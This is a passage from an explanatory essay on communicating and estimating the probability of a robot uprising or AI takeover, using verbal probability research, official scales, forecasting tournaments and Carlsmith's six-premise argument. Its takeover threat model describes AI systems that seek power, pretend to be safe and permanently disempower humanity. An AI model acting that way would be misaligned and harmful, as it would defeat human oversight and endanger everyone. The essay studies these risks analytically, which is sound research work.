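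Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of respondents gave a figure within 10 points of the most common answer and fewer than 20% refused to quantify it.

| Expression | Most common answer, analysts | Share of analysts within 10 points | Most common answer, policy officers | Share of policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% | 90% | 94% |
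| Probably | 75% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% | 79% |
| Might | 50% | 66% | 50% | 59% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | 70% | 55% |

"Probably" and "unlikely" passed the test easily, while "possibly" and "serious possibility" failed it. Putting "possible" into a sentence raised agreement among analysts only to 56%. When a respondent marked several adjacent figures, Wark recorded their average, and he noted that Kent's own range of 10 to 90 would have gone down as 50. The 50% he recorded for "possibly" therefore doesn't show that respondents thought possible events happen half the time. Some may have meant, as Kent did, that the word gives no odds.

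Wark's survey probably overstates how willing people were to translate words into numbers. Only one of the 303 respondents rejected numbers for every expression, but Wark suspected that most people who disliked the idea had not replied. He ran the survey informally and could not rule out collusion within offices. The survey is also about sixty years old, and its respondents worked in a profession that had been arguing about these words.

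Later research on other groups found a similar spread. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, cite a review in which the middle half of people's interpretations of "possible" covered as much as 43 percentage points. They add that the same words mean different things for different events. Most people thought "a good chance" of being assaulted was higher than "a good chance" of rain. How people read a probability phrase depends on how severe the event is and how often they think it happens. These two influences might have opposite effects for an uprising, which would be extremely severe but has never happened.

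A listener cannot correct for this by always adjusting in one direction. In 1951 the policy staff heard lower odds than Kent had intended, but ten years later President Kennedy heard higher odds than his military advisers had intended. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs plan, an invasion of Cuba by exiles, about a 30% chance of success, but told Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable and authorised the invasion, which failed.

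### What "can" and "could" suggest

Wark asked people to match words with probabilities, whereas the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen asked which outcome in a range a word brings to mind. In *Verbal Probabilities*, Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova (2014) gave people a sample of laptop batteries that had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. People chose low values when asked how long it was *certain* that a battery would last, but values at or near the maximum when asked how long it was *possible* for one to last, although few batteries lasted that long. In a second experiment, people also preferred high values for several other probability phrases.

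The extreme can also be a small number. In a third experiment, people often described maximum speed by giving a short time, so what can possibly happen may be the shortest duration. In a fourth, participants heard the phrases and inferred the range of outcomes. They were partly aware that speakers choose outcomes from the top of that range.

Teigen and Filkukova (2013), in *Can > Will*, found that speakers use "can" for outcomes at the extreme of what they think might happen, but listeners believe those outcomes are probable. Listeners may make this mistake even when they are partly aware of it.

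Teigen's battery experiment was not about AI, so applying it to uprisings is an inference, but the same misunderstanding could easily arise. Suppose a researcher thinks that machines able to overthrow human control would most likely arrive around 2070, if they arrive at all, and that 2035 is the earliest date she can imagine. If a reporter asks how soon it could happen, she will truthfully answer "2035". A reader who takes that as her expected date is off by 35 years and may be wrong to assume she expects it at all. She could prevent this by giving a probability with the date, for instance by saying that an uprising could happen by 2035 but she gives it one chance in five hundred.

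The problem may be worse with forecasts about AI. People in the battery experiment could see the whole range, so they knew that 3.5 hours was its upper end. Readers of an AI forecast usually see only one date and can't tell where it falls among the dates the forecaster considered.

### Official scales

Governments and scientific bodies have tried to solve the problem as Kent did, by defining the words. The US intelligence agencies' standard, ICD 203, has had a seven-step scale since 2015. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale of likelihood terms. The two scales define "unlikely" differently, and neither includes "possible".

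| | "Unlikely" | Most improbable category | "Possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent | about 25% | "almost certainly not", 2–12% | no odds |
| Wark's respondents | 10–30% | "some slight chance", 0–20% | no agreed meaning |
| ICD 203 | 20–45% | "remote", 1–5% | absent |
| IPCC | 0–33% | "exceptionally unlikely", 0–1% | absent |

Suppose a researcher gives an uprising by 2100 a 2% chance and calls it "unlikely". The IPCC's definition allows this, though "very unlikely", which covers 0–10%, would be more informative. An intelligence analyst who applied ICD 203 would take her to mean at least 20%, ten times her actual figure. She would have to say "remote" to convey 2% to him, and a newspaper reader might well take that word as a dismissal.

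All of these scales also distinguish poorly between very low probabilities. The IPCC's lowest category includes both a 1 in 150 chance and a 1 in 30 million chance. The difference seldom matters for a local flood, but people who discuss the end of human control disagree over probabilities in that range.

Some statements that sound like probabilities are about confidence. Both bodies distinguish how likely an event is from how confident the authors are in their judgement. Someone might put an uprising at 1% with low confidence, for example, because she expects the next good argument to change her mind. Friedman and colleagues found that analysts often seem to confuse likelihood and confidence. The 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's election included a guide to fourteen probability terms, but its key judgements used none of them. They used "high confidence" and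 "moderate confidence" instead, which left readers to guess at the odds.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the nearest equivalent to an IPCC assessment for AI, states that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and does not rate it on a likelihood scale. Reporting disagreement is closer to stating low confidence than low probability. The choice is defensible, since no single category could represent experts who disagree that widely. But a reader used to official scales may assume that the absence of a strong word such as "likely" means the report rates the event as improbable, which it does not.

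### "Cannot rule out"

People can also hedge when they are about to find out the answer. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Reuters (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had also paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, 25 days after its hedged statement, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the critical level (*Path to Astra*, OpenAI, September 2026).

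The August statement would have been literally true at any probability above zero, but anyone who took it to mean a tiny chance would have been badly misled. A company has little reason to announce this about a model that is nowhere near the threshold, and the company had tested Astra and was already restricting work on it. Readers could reasonably infer from those facts that the probability was substantial.

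One case does not show that whatever experts cannot rule out usually turns out to be true, especially since people rarely notice the hedges that come to nothing. OpenAI's claim was also about what a model could do, which its developer can test. An AI researcher who tells a reporter that she cannot rule out a robot uprising has typically run no test that came out close to a threshold, and she may only be answering a question that nobody could honestly answer with "no". "Cannot rule out" is therefore much weaker evidence from her than it was from OpenAI, and a listener has to ask what prompted the words.

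The purpose of the phrase differs too. OpenAI used it to explain why it was taking precautions before it knew the answer. That is close to the use Kent wanted for "possible". OpenAI did not need to estimate the odds precisely to decide to pause some internal work.

### From a hedge to a number

Asking people for numbers may not avoid these difficulties. A person who believes only that something is very unlikely has to turn that belief into a figure, and the figure can depend heavily on how the question is asked.

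*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions, debated their estimates of threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median estimate of a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The question covered extinction from AI by any route, not specifically an uprising.

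In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". It first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including the 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes a US president. The median estimate for extinction from AI was now 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller than the earlier 2 per cent, or 1 in 50.

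The institute had replaced percentages with "1 in X" and, at the same time, added examples, several of them of very rare events. The examples may have served as anchors, shifting people's estimates towards the numbers they had just read. Someone who has just read about lightning and presidents might think in millions. The format may also have mattered on its own. A percentage below 1% has to be written as a decimal, whereas X can be as large as one likes. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups, so that each format could be tested with and without the examples.

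Research on how people *read* probabilities suggests that the format has some effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a risk as smaller when it appears as a percentage, such as 5%, than when it appears as a frequency, such as 1 in 20 people. If "1 in 1,000" sounds more threatening than "0.1%", a person who wants to convey that extinction is very unlikely may choose a much larger X to give the same impression. But the effect is fairly modest, and it would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 600,000, so the examples probably explain much of the difference.

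Answers can vary widely even when everyone gives percentages. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans how likely they thought extinction from AI was by 2100. The median answer was around 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. Some people who wrote 1% may have meant exactly that, while others may have wanted the smallest convenient number and would have written one in a million if the form had encouraged smaller answers.

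Many respondents probably had no settled number in mind and chose one that suited the question, so 1 in 30 million is not necessarily closer to the public's real opinion than 2%. Taken literally, the lower figure makes extinction from AI by 2100 a third as likely as a random newborn one day becoming president, and few respondents can have had grounds for that comparison.

Any effect on experts matters more, because people quote their estimates as evidence. A reader commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's post about its results, asked whether the experts' high figures for AI might also be an artefact of the question's format. The institute had not asked its experts or superforecasters the "1 in X" version, so the size of any effect on them is unknown. It may well be smaller, because many of the experts had thought about the subject for years and superforecasters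 work with probabilities all the time. But even an effect thousands of times weaker than the one on the public would be important. If a different format lowered the experts' median of 3% by a factor of 100, the median would be 0.03%.

Wording affects experts' answers too. In the survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers asked some AI experts by what year an event would reach a given probability, and others how probable it would be by a given year. The two forms are logically equivalent, but the answers differed on every prediction question, and the researchers averaged them. The survey covered probabilities of 10% and above, so it doesn't show how experts would respond to a question about one chance in a thousand or a million.

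Ezra Karger, research director of the institute that organised the tournament, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's numbers might be too high or too low. The institute also listed better methods for eliciting such forecasts among its research plans in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (its abbreviation for the tournament).

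### How much accuracy words cost

A sceptic might prefer to keep the words if numbers depend so much on the question. The US National Intelligence Council gave a similar reason in 2007, when it said that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Researchers can test whether the extra precision in a numerical forecast contains any information, but only for events whose outcomes are known.

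Friedman and colleagues tested how replacing numerical probabilities with words affects accuracy. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament on world politics. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers first scored the original forecasts by their squared error (the Brier score), where 0 is perfect. They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the verbal category it fell into, as if the forecaster had used only words, and scored it again.

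| What the forecaster could say | Categories | Average increase in error, everyone | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 terms | 7 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal steps | 7 | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| "We believe" or its opposite | 2 | 31.4% | 562.0% |

For most people, then, a good seven-word scale loses very little information. The large losses come from the vaguest language and fall mainly on the most accurate forecasters, who have the most information to lose. The comparison also favors words, because it assumes that all listeners know the scale and interpret it correctly. Wark's survey and the Yugoslav estimate suggest that they don't.

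Rounding can do the most harm to forecasts of rare events. Suppose a forecaster says 1% about a hundred events and exactly one of them happens. Her average squared error is 0.0099. On a scale of seven equal steps, the lowest category runs from 0 to 14%, so rounding to its midpoint turns each forecast into 7% and raises the error by 36%, to 0.0135. If she had said 44% about events that happen 44% of the time, rounding by the same six points to 50% would have raised her error by only about 1.5%. Rounding to the categories in ICD 203 does less harm because its lowest category is narrow.

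Jeffrey Friedman drew the same conclusion from an early version of the research. In *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, on the website of the Early Warning Project, which forecasts mass atrocities, he said that forecasters gained most from precision "when describing very small probabilities" and could reliably tell a 5% chance from a 2% chance. The published article supports this only for superforecasters. When the researchers rounded forecasts of 0 to 14% to a single value, superforecasters' errors grew by an average of 85.8%. For forecasters as a whole the average increase was 3.4%, and on the typical question rounding slightly improved their accuracy, presumably because many of them had been too confident and rounding moved their forecasts away from zero.

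The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and Friedman and colleagues warn that their data cannot describe forecasts made several years ahead. An estimate for an uprising by 2100 covers more than seventy years. It may also require distinguishing between probabilities far below 1%, a range in which even the best forecasters have had little chance to demonstrate their accuracy.

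They recommend giving a number along with the word. A researcher could say that she thinks an uprising by 2100 is unlikely, at perhaps 2%, and that she would not be surprised if another month of study changed her estimate to 0.2% or 10%. Her listeners could still disagree with her, but they would not have to guess whether she meant odds of one in five or four in five, as the Policy Planning Staff did in 1951.

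## Putting a probability on an event that has never happened

Forecasters can't estimate the probability of a robot insurrection from past cases, because there are none. They can instead base an estimate on the number of years without one, break the event into steps and estimate the probability of each, or allow for the chance that their own reasoning is mistaken. The resulting estimates differ so much that some critics think governments should ignore them all.

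### Counting the years without an uprising

In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to turn a run of years without an event into a probability. His rule of succession assumes that the event has the same unknown chance, p, of happening every year, and that before anyone looks at the record, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n years without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average over all values of p is

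P(no event in n years) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the chance of n + m years without the event is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that, after n quiet years, the next m will be quiet too, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Otherwise the event happens at least once, so

P(event in the next m years) = 1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1)

To apply this to an uprising, someone has to decide when to start counting. Here are three possible starting points, with the chance each implies for the ten years after 2026.

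| Counting starts with | Years without an uprising (n) | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The first humans, about 300,000 years ago | 300,000 | 10/300,011, or 0.003% |
| The Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, 1956 | 70 | 10/81, or 12% |
| The release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 10/15, or 67% |

The highest figure is 20,000 times the lowest, although all three come from the same formula and the same fact, that no uprising has happened. The rule can't help anyone choose among them, because the user picks the starting date and nothing in the calculation tests it. Choosing well requires knowing in which years an uprising could have happened. The 300,000 years are a poor choice for the same reason that a person's clean record from before they learned to drive is no evidence about their driving. Starting in 1956 or 2022 has the same problem, because neither the computers of 1956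 nor ChatGPT in 2022 could have overthrown anyone.

Someone who thinks that no system has been capable of an uprising might therefore set n to zero. The rule then gives 10/11, or 91%, which she should not believe. The figure comes entirely from the assumption that all values of p are equally likely, which amounts to a 50% chance in the first year. Seventy years without an uprising largely outweigh that assumption, but four do not. The unit of time also matters when the record is this short. Counting in days instead of years raises the four-year estimate from 67% to 71% but hardly changes the seventy-year estimate of 12%.

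Laplace knew that the rule was for people who had only the count. From 5,000 years of sunrises, he calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, but he added that anyone who understood why it rises would be far more confident. People also know a good deal about AI that the count leaves out, above all that the systems get more capable every year, so a constant hazard rate is hard to defend.

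A forecaster could instead look for a reference class, a set of past events that resemble an uprising. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) list some that people have tried: animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. They object that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. They accept that choosing a reference class always takes some intuition. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been unprecedented but could still be seen as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI resembles past events far less than a Greek exit would have.

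Astronomers can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, though nobody has ever seen one. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and because the frequency falls with size in a regular way, they can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large a catastrophic impact would be, because the data indicate how much energy would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests. The method works because the system is purely physical. Even in this case, as the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, nobody can reliably estimate whether humanity would manage to deflect the asteroid.

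The same kind of extrapolation is much less convincing where people are involved. titotal takes a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which larger attacks are rarer in a regular pattern, and extends the pattern to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a probability of 3 in a billion for the next fifty years, which he advises readers not to take seriously. The largest death tolls in the data are about a thousand times the smallest, and the extrapolation extends to a toll ten million times larger still. If the pattern curved down very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times smaller. A similar study of deaths from AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but its data would come from today's systems, which are not the ones people fear.

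### Multiplying out the steps

Another approach is to list the steps needed for an uprising to succeed and estimate the probability of each. In the best-known example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) set out six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
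|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that make plans, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
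| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the first five premises gives a 5.4% chance of what is in effect a robot insurrection by 2070. Including the last premise gives about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. An insurrection would not automatically be a catastrophe, because someone might expect the machines to create a good future.

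Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure. He put the third premise at only 40% partly because developers would be watching for systems that pretended to be safe. He expected smaller failures to serve as warnings before any trillion-dollar one, but doubted that every developer would heed them. He also noted that a trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is still far short of humanity losing all its power.

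In May 2022 he revised the total to more than 10%. His note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had reconsidered. He had called the original estimate "highly-unstable" and said it moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what considerations he had in mind. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

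Multiplying in this way works even if the premises depend on one another, as long as each credence takes account of the earlier premises. That is hard to do, because a person has to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that governments and companies will be careless about AI. If they are careless, she gives premise 4 a probability of 80%, and premise 5 the same probability given premise 4. If they are careful, she gives each 20%. Her probability for both premises together should then be 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 34%. She would get only 25% if she averaged each premise over the two cases and multiplied 50% by 50%. This is too low because a trillion-dollar disaster would be strong evidence that people had been careless, so once she assumes premise 4 she should raise premise 5 from 50% to 68%.

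Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In 2015 Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which works out to 1.6%. But a candidate who survives the early stages has shown he is stronger than people thought. If Silver had kept 50% for the first stage and used 80% for each of the other five, he would have got 16%.

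The number of premises can also affect the estimate. People are reluctant to assign 99% to anything, and if someone never goes above 90%, an argument with ten premises can't come out higher than 35%, however good it is. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by rewriting his argument with three premises, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. Using few premises is also risky, because one plausible-sounding premise may hide several conditions that must all be met.

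A larger problem is that the product covers only one route. Carlsmith acknowledged that his figure was a lower bound even for catastrophes of the kind he was describing. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or might deploy one by accident. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases. This could easily be too little if there are several of them. If the main route has a probability of 5% and three unrelated ones have 2% each, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

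1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 10.6%

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, by the forecaster Eli Lifland, objects that Carlsmith's report presents the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when the real task is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Lifland thought this framing might bias people towards low estimates of the risk, a worry he compared to one Nate Soares had raised. A catastrophe that needs six things to go wrong looks improbable, but if safety needs six things to go right and each has a 90% chance, the chance of reaching safety is only 53%. Carlsmith had restated his argument in positive terms and got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. This doesn't answer Lifland, because it tested whether the wording affected Carlsmith's estimate but kept the same steps.

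Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model that treats humanity's protections against AI as a series of layers. He argues that someone with no opinion about any of the layers should assign doom a higher probability than she might first suppose, because of the way the layers depend on each other. So the arrangement of the steps in a forecast can affect the result as much as the figures do, and forecasters usually choose the arrangement before considering any figures.

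### When each step is itself uncertain

Carlsmith had to choose one figure for each premise, although he was unsure about all of them. Alex Bates, a health economist, argued that this uncertainty has a surprising effect on the combined probability. His essay won a $25,000 third prize in a contest on the future of AI run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

Bates asked 42 members of online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step toward a catastrophe in which an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. The steps were a version of Carlsmith's, without the 2070 deadline. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The mean of the 5,000 products was about 9.6%, but more than half were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more.

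The results are lopsided because high and low answers don't cancel out in a product. Six answers of 60% multiply to about 5%. If four answers are 60% and the fifth is 10%, the product is 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% can't raise it. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that a small number of high-risk possibilities pull up the mean. He compared relying on the mean to running a clothes shop on the knowledge that the average person has slightly fewer than two legs.

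Bates therefore used another kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds, for his headline figure of 1.6%. Critics objected that this is the wrong average for anyone who has to act. Suppose one urn has 1 red ball in 100 and another has 49 in 100. Someone tosses a coin to pick an urn and then draws a ball from it. Over many repetitions the ball is red 25% of the time, the ordinary average of 1% and 49%. To get the geometric mean of the odds, one converts the percentages into odds of 1/99 and 49/51, multiplies them, takes the square root, and converts the result back into a probability, which is about 9%. A gambler who wins $80 if the ball is red and loses $20 otherwise will gain $5 a bet on average, but one who believed the 9% figure would expect to lose $11 and would turn the bet down.

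Bates chose the geometric mean of odds because forecasters often use it to combine different people's opinions, and it has a good record at that. But the critics are right about credence. For someone unsure which urn she has, the probability of a red ball is the ordinary average. Bates replied that he had no strong attachment to his average and that his point was about the spread of results. That point holds up better, because a mean of 9.6% doesn't show whether the risk is close to zero or close to 50%, and knowing this could be very useful to a researcher deciding what to study next.

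Another problem is that drawing each step's answer at random from a different person breaks up patterns in the answers, since pessimists tend to give high answers to several of the questions and optimists low ones. When Bates multiplied each person's own answers instead, the ordinary mean rose from 9.6% to about 17%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. He called correlation between the steps the biggest limitation of the essay. Both averages also depend on the opinions of 42 people who chose to answer a questionnaire about AI risk.

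### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these calculations assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. This hardly matters when the answer is 10%, but it can matter enormously when the answer is one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated the probability of the disaster *if her argument is sound*. If X is the disaster and A is "the argument is sound", the overall probability is

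P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where the bar means "given".

Suppose a computer scientist has a careful argument that the chance of an uprising this century is one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the chance of an uprising is 5%. Her own probability should be

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000501

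or about one in 2,000. This is 500 times the computer scientist's figure, even though the reader is 99% sure that he is right. Nearly all of it comes from the small chance that he is wrong. If he had put the risk at 2% instead, the same doubts would have raised her figure only to 2.03%.

To judge how often published arguments fail, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones, and they take this as a minimum, since a paper can have a serious flaw without anyone retracting it. They also divide the ways an argument can fail into three: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply it badly, or someone may get the sums wrong. The chance that an argument is sound is then

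P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Someone who is 99%, 95% and 99% confident in these should be 93% confident in the argument as a whole. Simple mistakes are common even when lives depend on the answer. About 1–2% of the drug doses that hospital staff give are wrong. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

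Ord and colleagues applied their method to physicists' assurances that particle colliders would not destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is nearly that reliable. An AI researcher who gives an uprising one chance in a billion has the same problem, and her argument probably rests on much shakier theory than particle physics.

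Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is extremely low, doubt about the argument behind it can raise it a lot but lower it only slightly, because almost any other figure is higher. This is their reply to the objection that a flawed argument could just as well have overstated the danger. They add that doubt tends to lower very high estimates. Suppose someone finds an argument for a 95% chance of extinction, gives the argument a 20% chance of being mistaken, and would put the risk at 10% if it were. Her overall estimate is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 78%.

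Independent arguments reduce the doubt that a single argument leaves, even though each of them might also be flawed. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. Arguments about AI are seldom this independent, since people on each side tend to share assumptions about what intelligence can do.

The method's weak point is that it requires a guess at the risk that remains if the argument fails. The reader's answer of one in 2,000 depends almost entirely on her guess of 5% for that risk. A guess of 0.1% would have given about one in 91,000. The formula is good at exposing false confidence in tiny probabilities, but it can't supply a trustworthy estimate to replace them.

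### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability and that none works for existential risk from AI. That risk covers more than an uprising, but their reasons apply to an uprising too.

She can argue inductively, from past cases, as car insurers do. Here they think she fails because there is no suitable reference class.

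A forecaster can deduce a probability from a model of how the world works. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who says he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect that night, because he has worked out that the man is breaking open busts of Napoleon one at a time to find a jewel. Asteroid forecasts depend partly on this kind of reasoning. For AI, people have tried to predict when machines will match human intelligence by estimating how many computations the brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor think the assumptions behind these predictions are far more tenuous than those about asteroids, and the predictions don't cover whether anyone would lose control of the machines.

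A forecaster can also offer a subjective probability and ask people to trust her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call these probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite the 2022 tournament of specialists and superforecasters, where estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of at least 100 even between fairly typical members of the two groups. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the participants' written reasons read like anyone else's speculation about superintelligence.

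Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to uprisings, so a good track record is a weaker reason than usual to trust a forecaster without following her reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor also show that ordinary scores can't be used to identify who is good at estimating very small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters disagree on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead.

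Scoring may even encourage high estimates. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has an incentive to stay near the top of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. Both suspicions are reasonable, but Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only biases that would make estimates too high. They set aside possible biases in the other direction on the grounds that advocates of restrictions cite the high figures and should have to justify them. That may be a fair rule for a public debate, but it isn't a reason to believe that the true figure is low.

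### Whether one can avoid giving a number

Some forecasters reply that people who refuse to give a probability still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which raises the question of how much. They also remark that a 15% chance of doom is about a thousand times higher than anything they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist. This puts their limit for optimists at around 0.015%. Although the limit is not an estimate of the risk, it is hard to see how they could have chosen it without some idea of what such probabilities mean.

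Forecasters also point out that changes of opinion are easier to see when they are expressed in numbers. In December 2021 the forecasting website Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% by 11 February, and the invasion came on 24 February. Over the same weeks, newspapers and politicians described an invasion as anything from a "distinct possibility" to something that would not happen. The invasion showed within three months that the forecasters had been moving in the right direction, but no one will be able to check a forecast about 2100 so soon.

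The best-known general defence of rough numbers is the blogger Scott Alexander's post "If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics". titotal explains the idea with the population of Tanzania. Someone who doesn't know the figure still knows that it is more than ten and less than a trillion. If she has to make a decision that depends on it, a guess that uses this knowledge is better than no guess. Carlsmith similarly says that people's actions often express bets about the future even if they never make an explicit forecast.

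People who decline to state a probability still imply one through their choices. Suppose a town could spend $1 million to remove the risk of a disaster that would cost it $1 billion, and decides not to. If the town cares only about money, it is acting as though the disaster had a probability below one in 1,000.

titotal accepts much of this but thinks it works less well for existential risks. A guess about Tanzania can only be so far out, because the country obviously has fewer than a billion people and more than a few thousand. The probability of extinction has no such floor, so a guess might be too high by a factor of a million. titotal also warns against false modesty. He imagines a friend, Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and feels it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone will not have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. So Ed says 5%. The best scientific estimate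 is about 1 in 14,000, which makes him wrong by a factor of 700. Ignorance of a subject is not in itself a reason to expect a dramatic event.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. But they object that governments owe the public a justification for costly decisions, and that the existing estimates of AI risk don't provide one. The implicit-number argument doesn't answer this objection, because a number can be unavoidable and still be badly founded. It also doesn't show that the number has to be exact, since the town's decision is as consistent with a probability of one in 2,000 as with one in 2 billion.

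### Giving a range

This suggests a middle position, which philosophers call imprecise probability. A person holds a range of credences, such as 0.1% to 10%, rather than a single one, and does not regard any figure in the range as better than the others. The limits that possibility theory sets on probability form such a range.

A range of probabilities suits cases where people don't know the odds. Theorists call this uncertainty, as distinct from risk, where the odds are known. Grossi applies this distinction to existential risk from AI. A roulette player faces risk, whereas the pundit in Lawson's example, asked about two obscure teams that have never met, faces uncertainty. A range from 0 to 100% would show the pundit's ignorance, which a single figure of 50% would hide. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that a forecaster's belief about such questions tends to be a wide range, although the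 usual scoring rules treat it as a single value.

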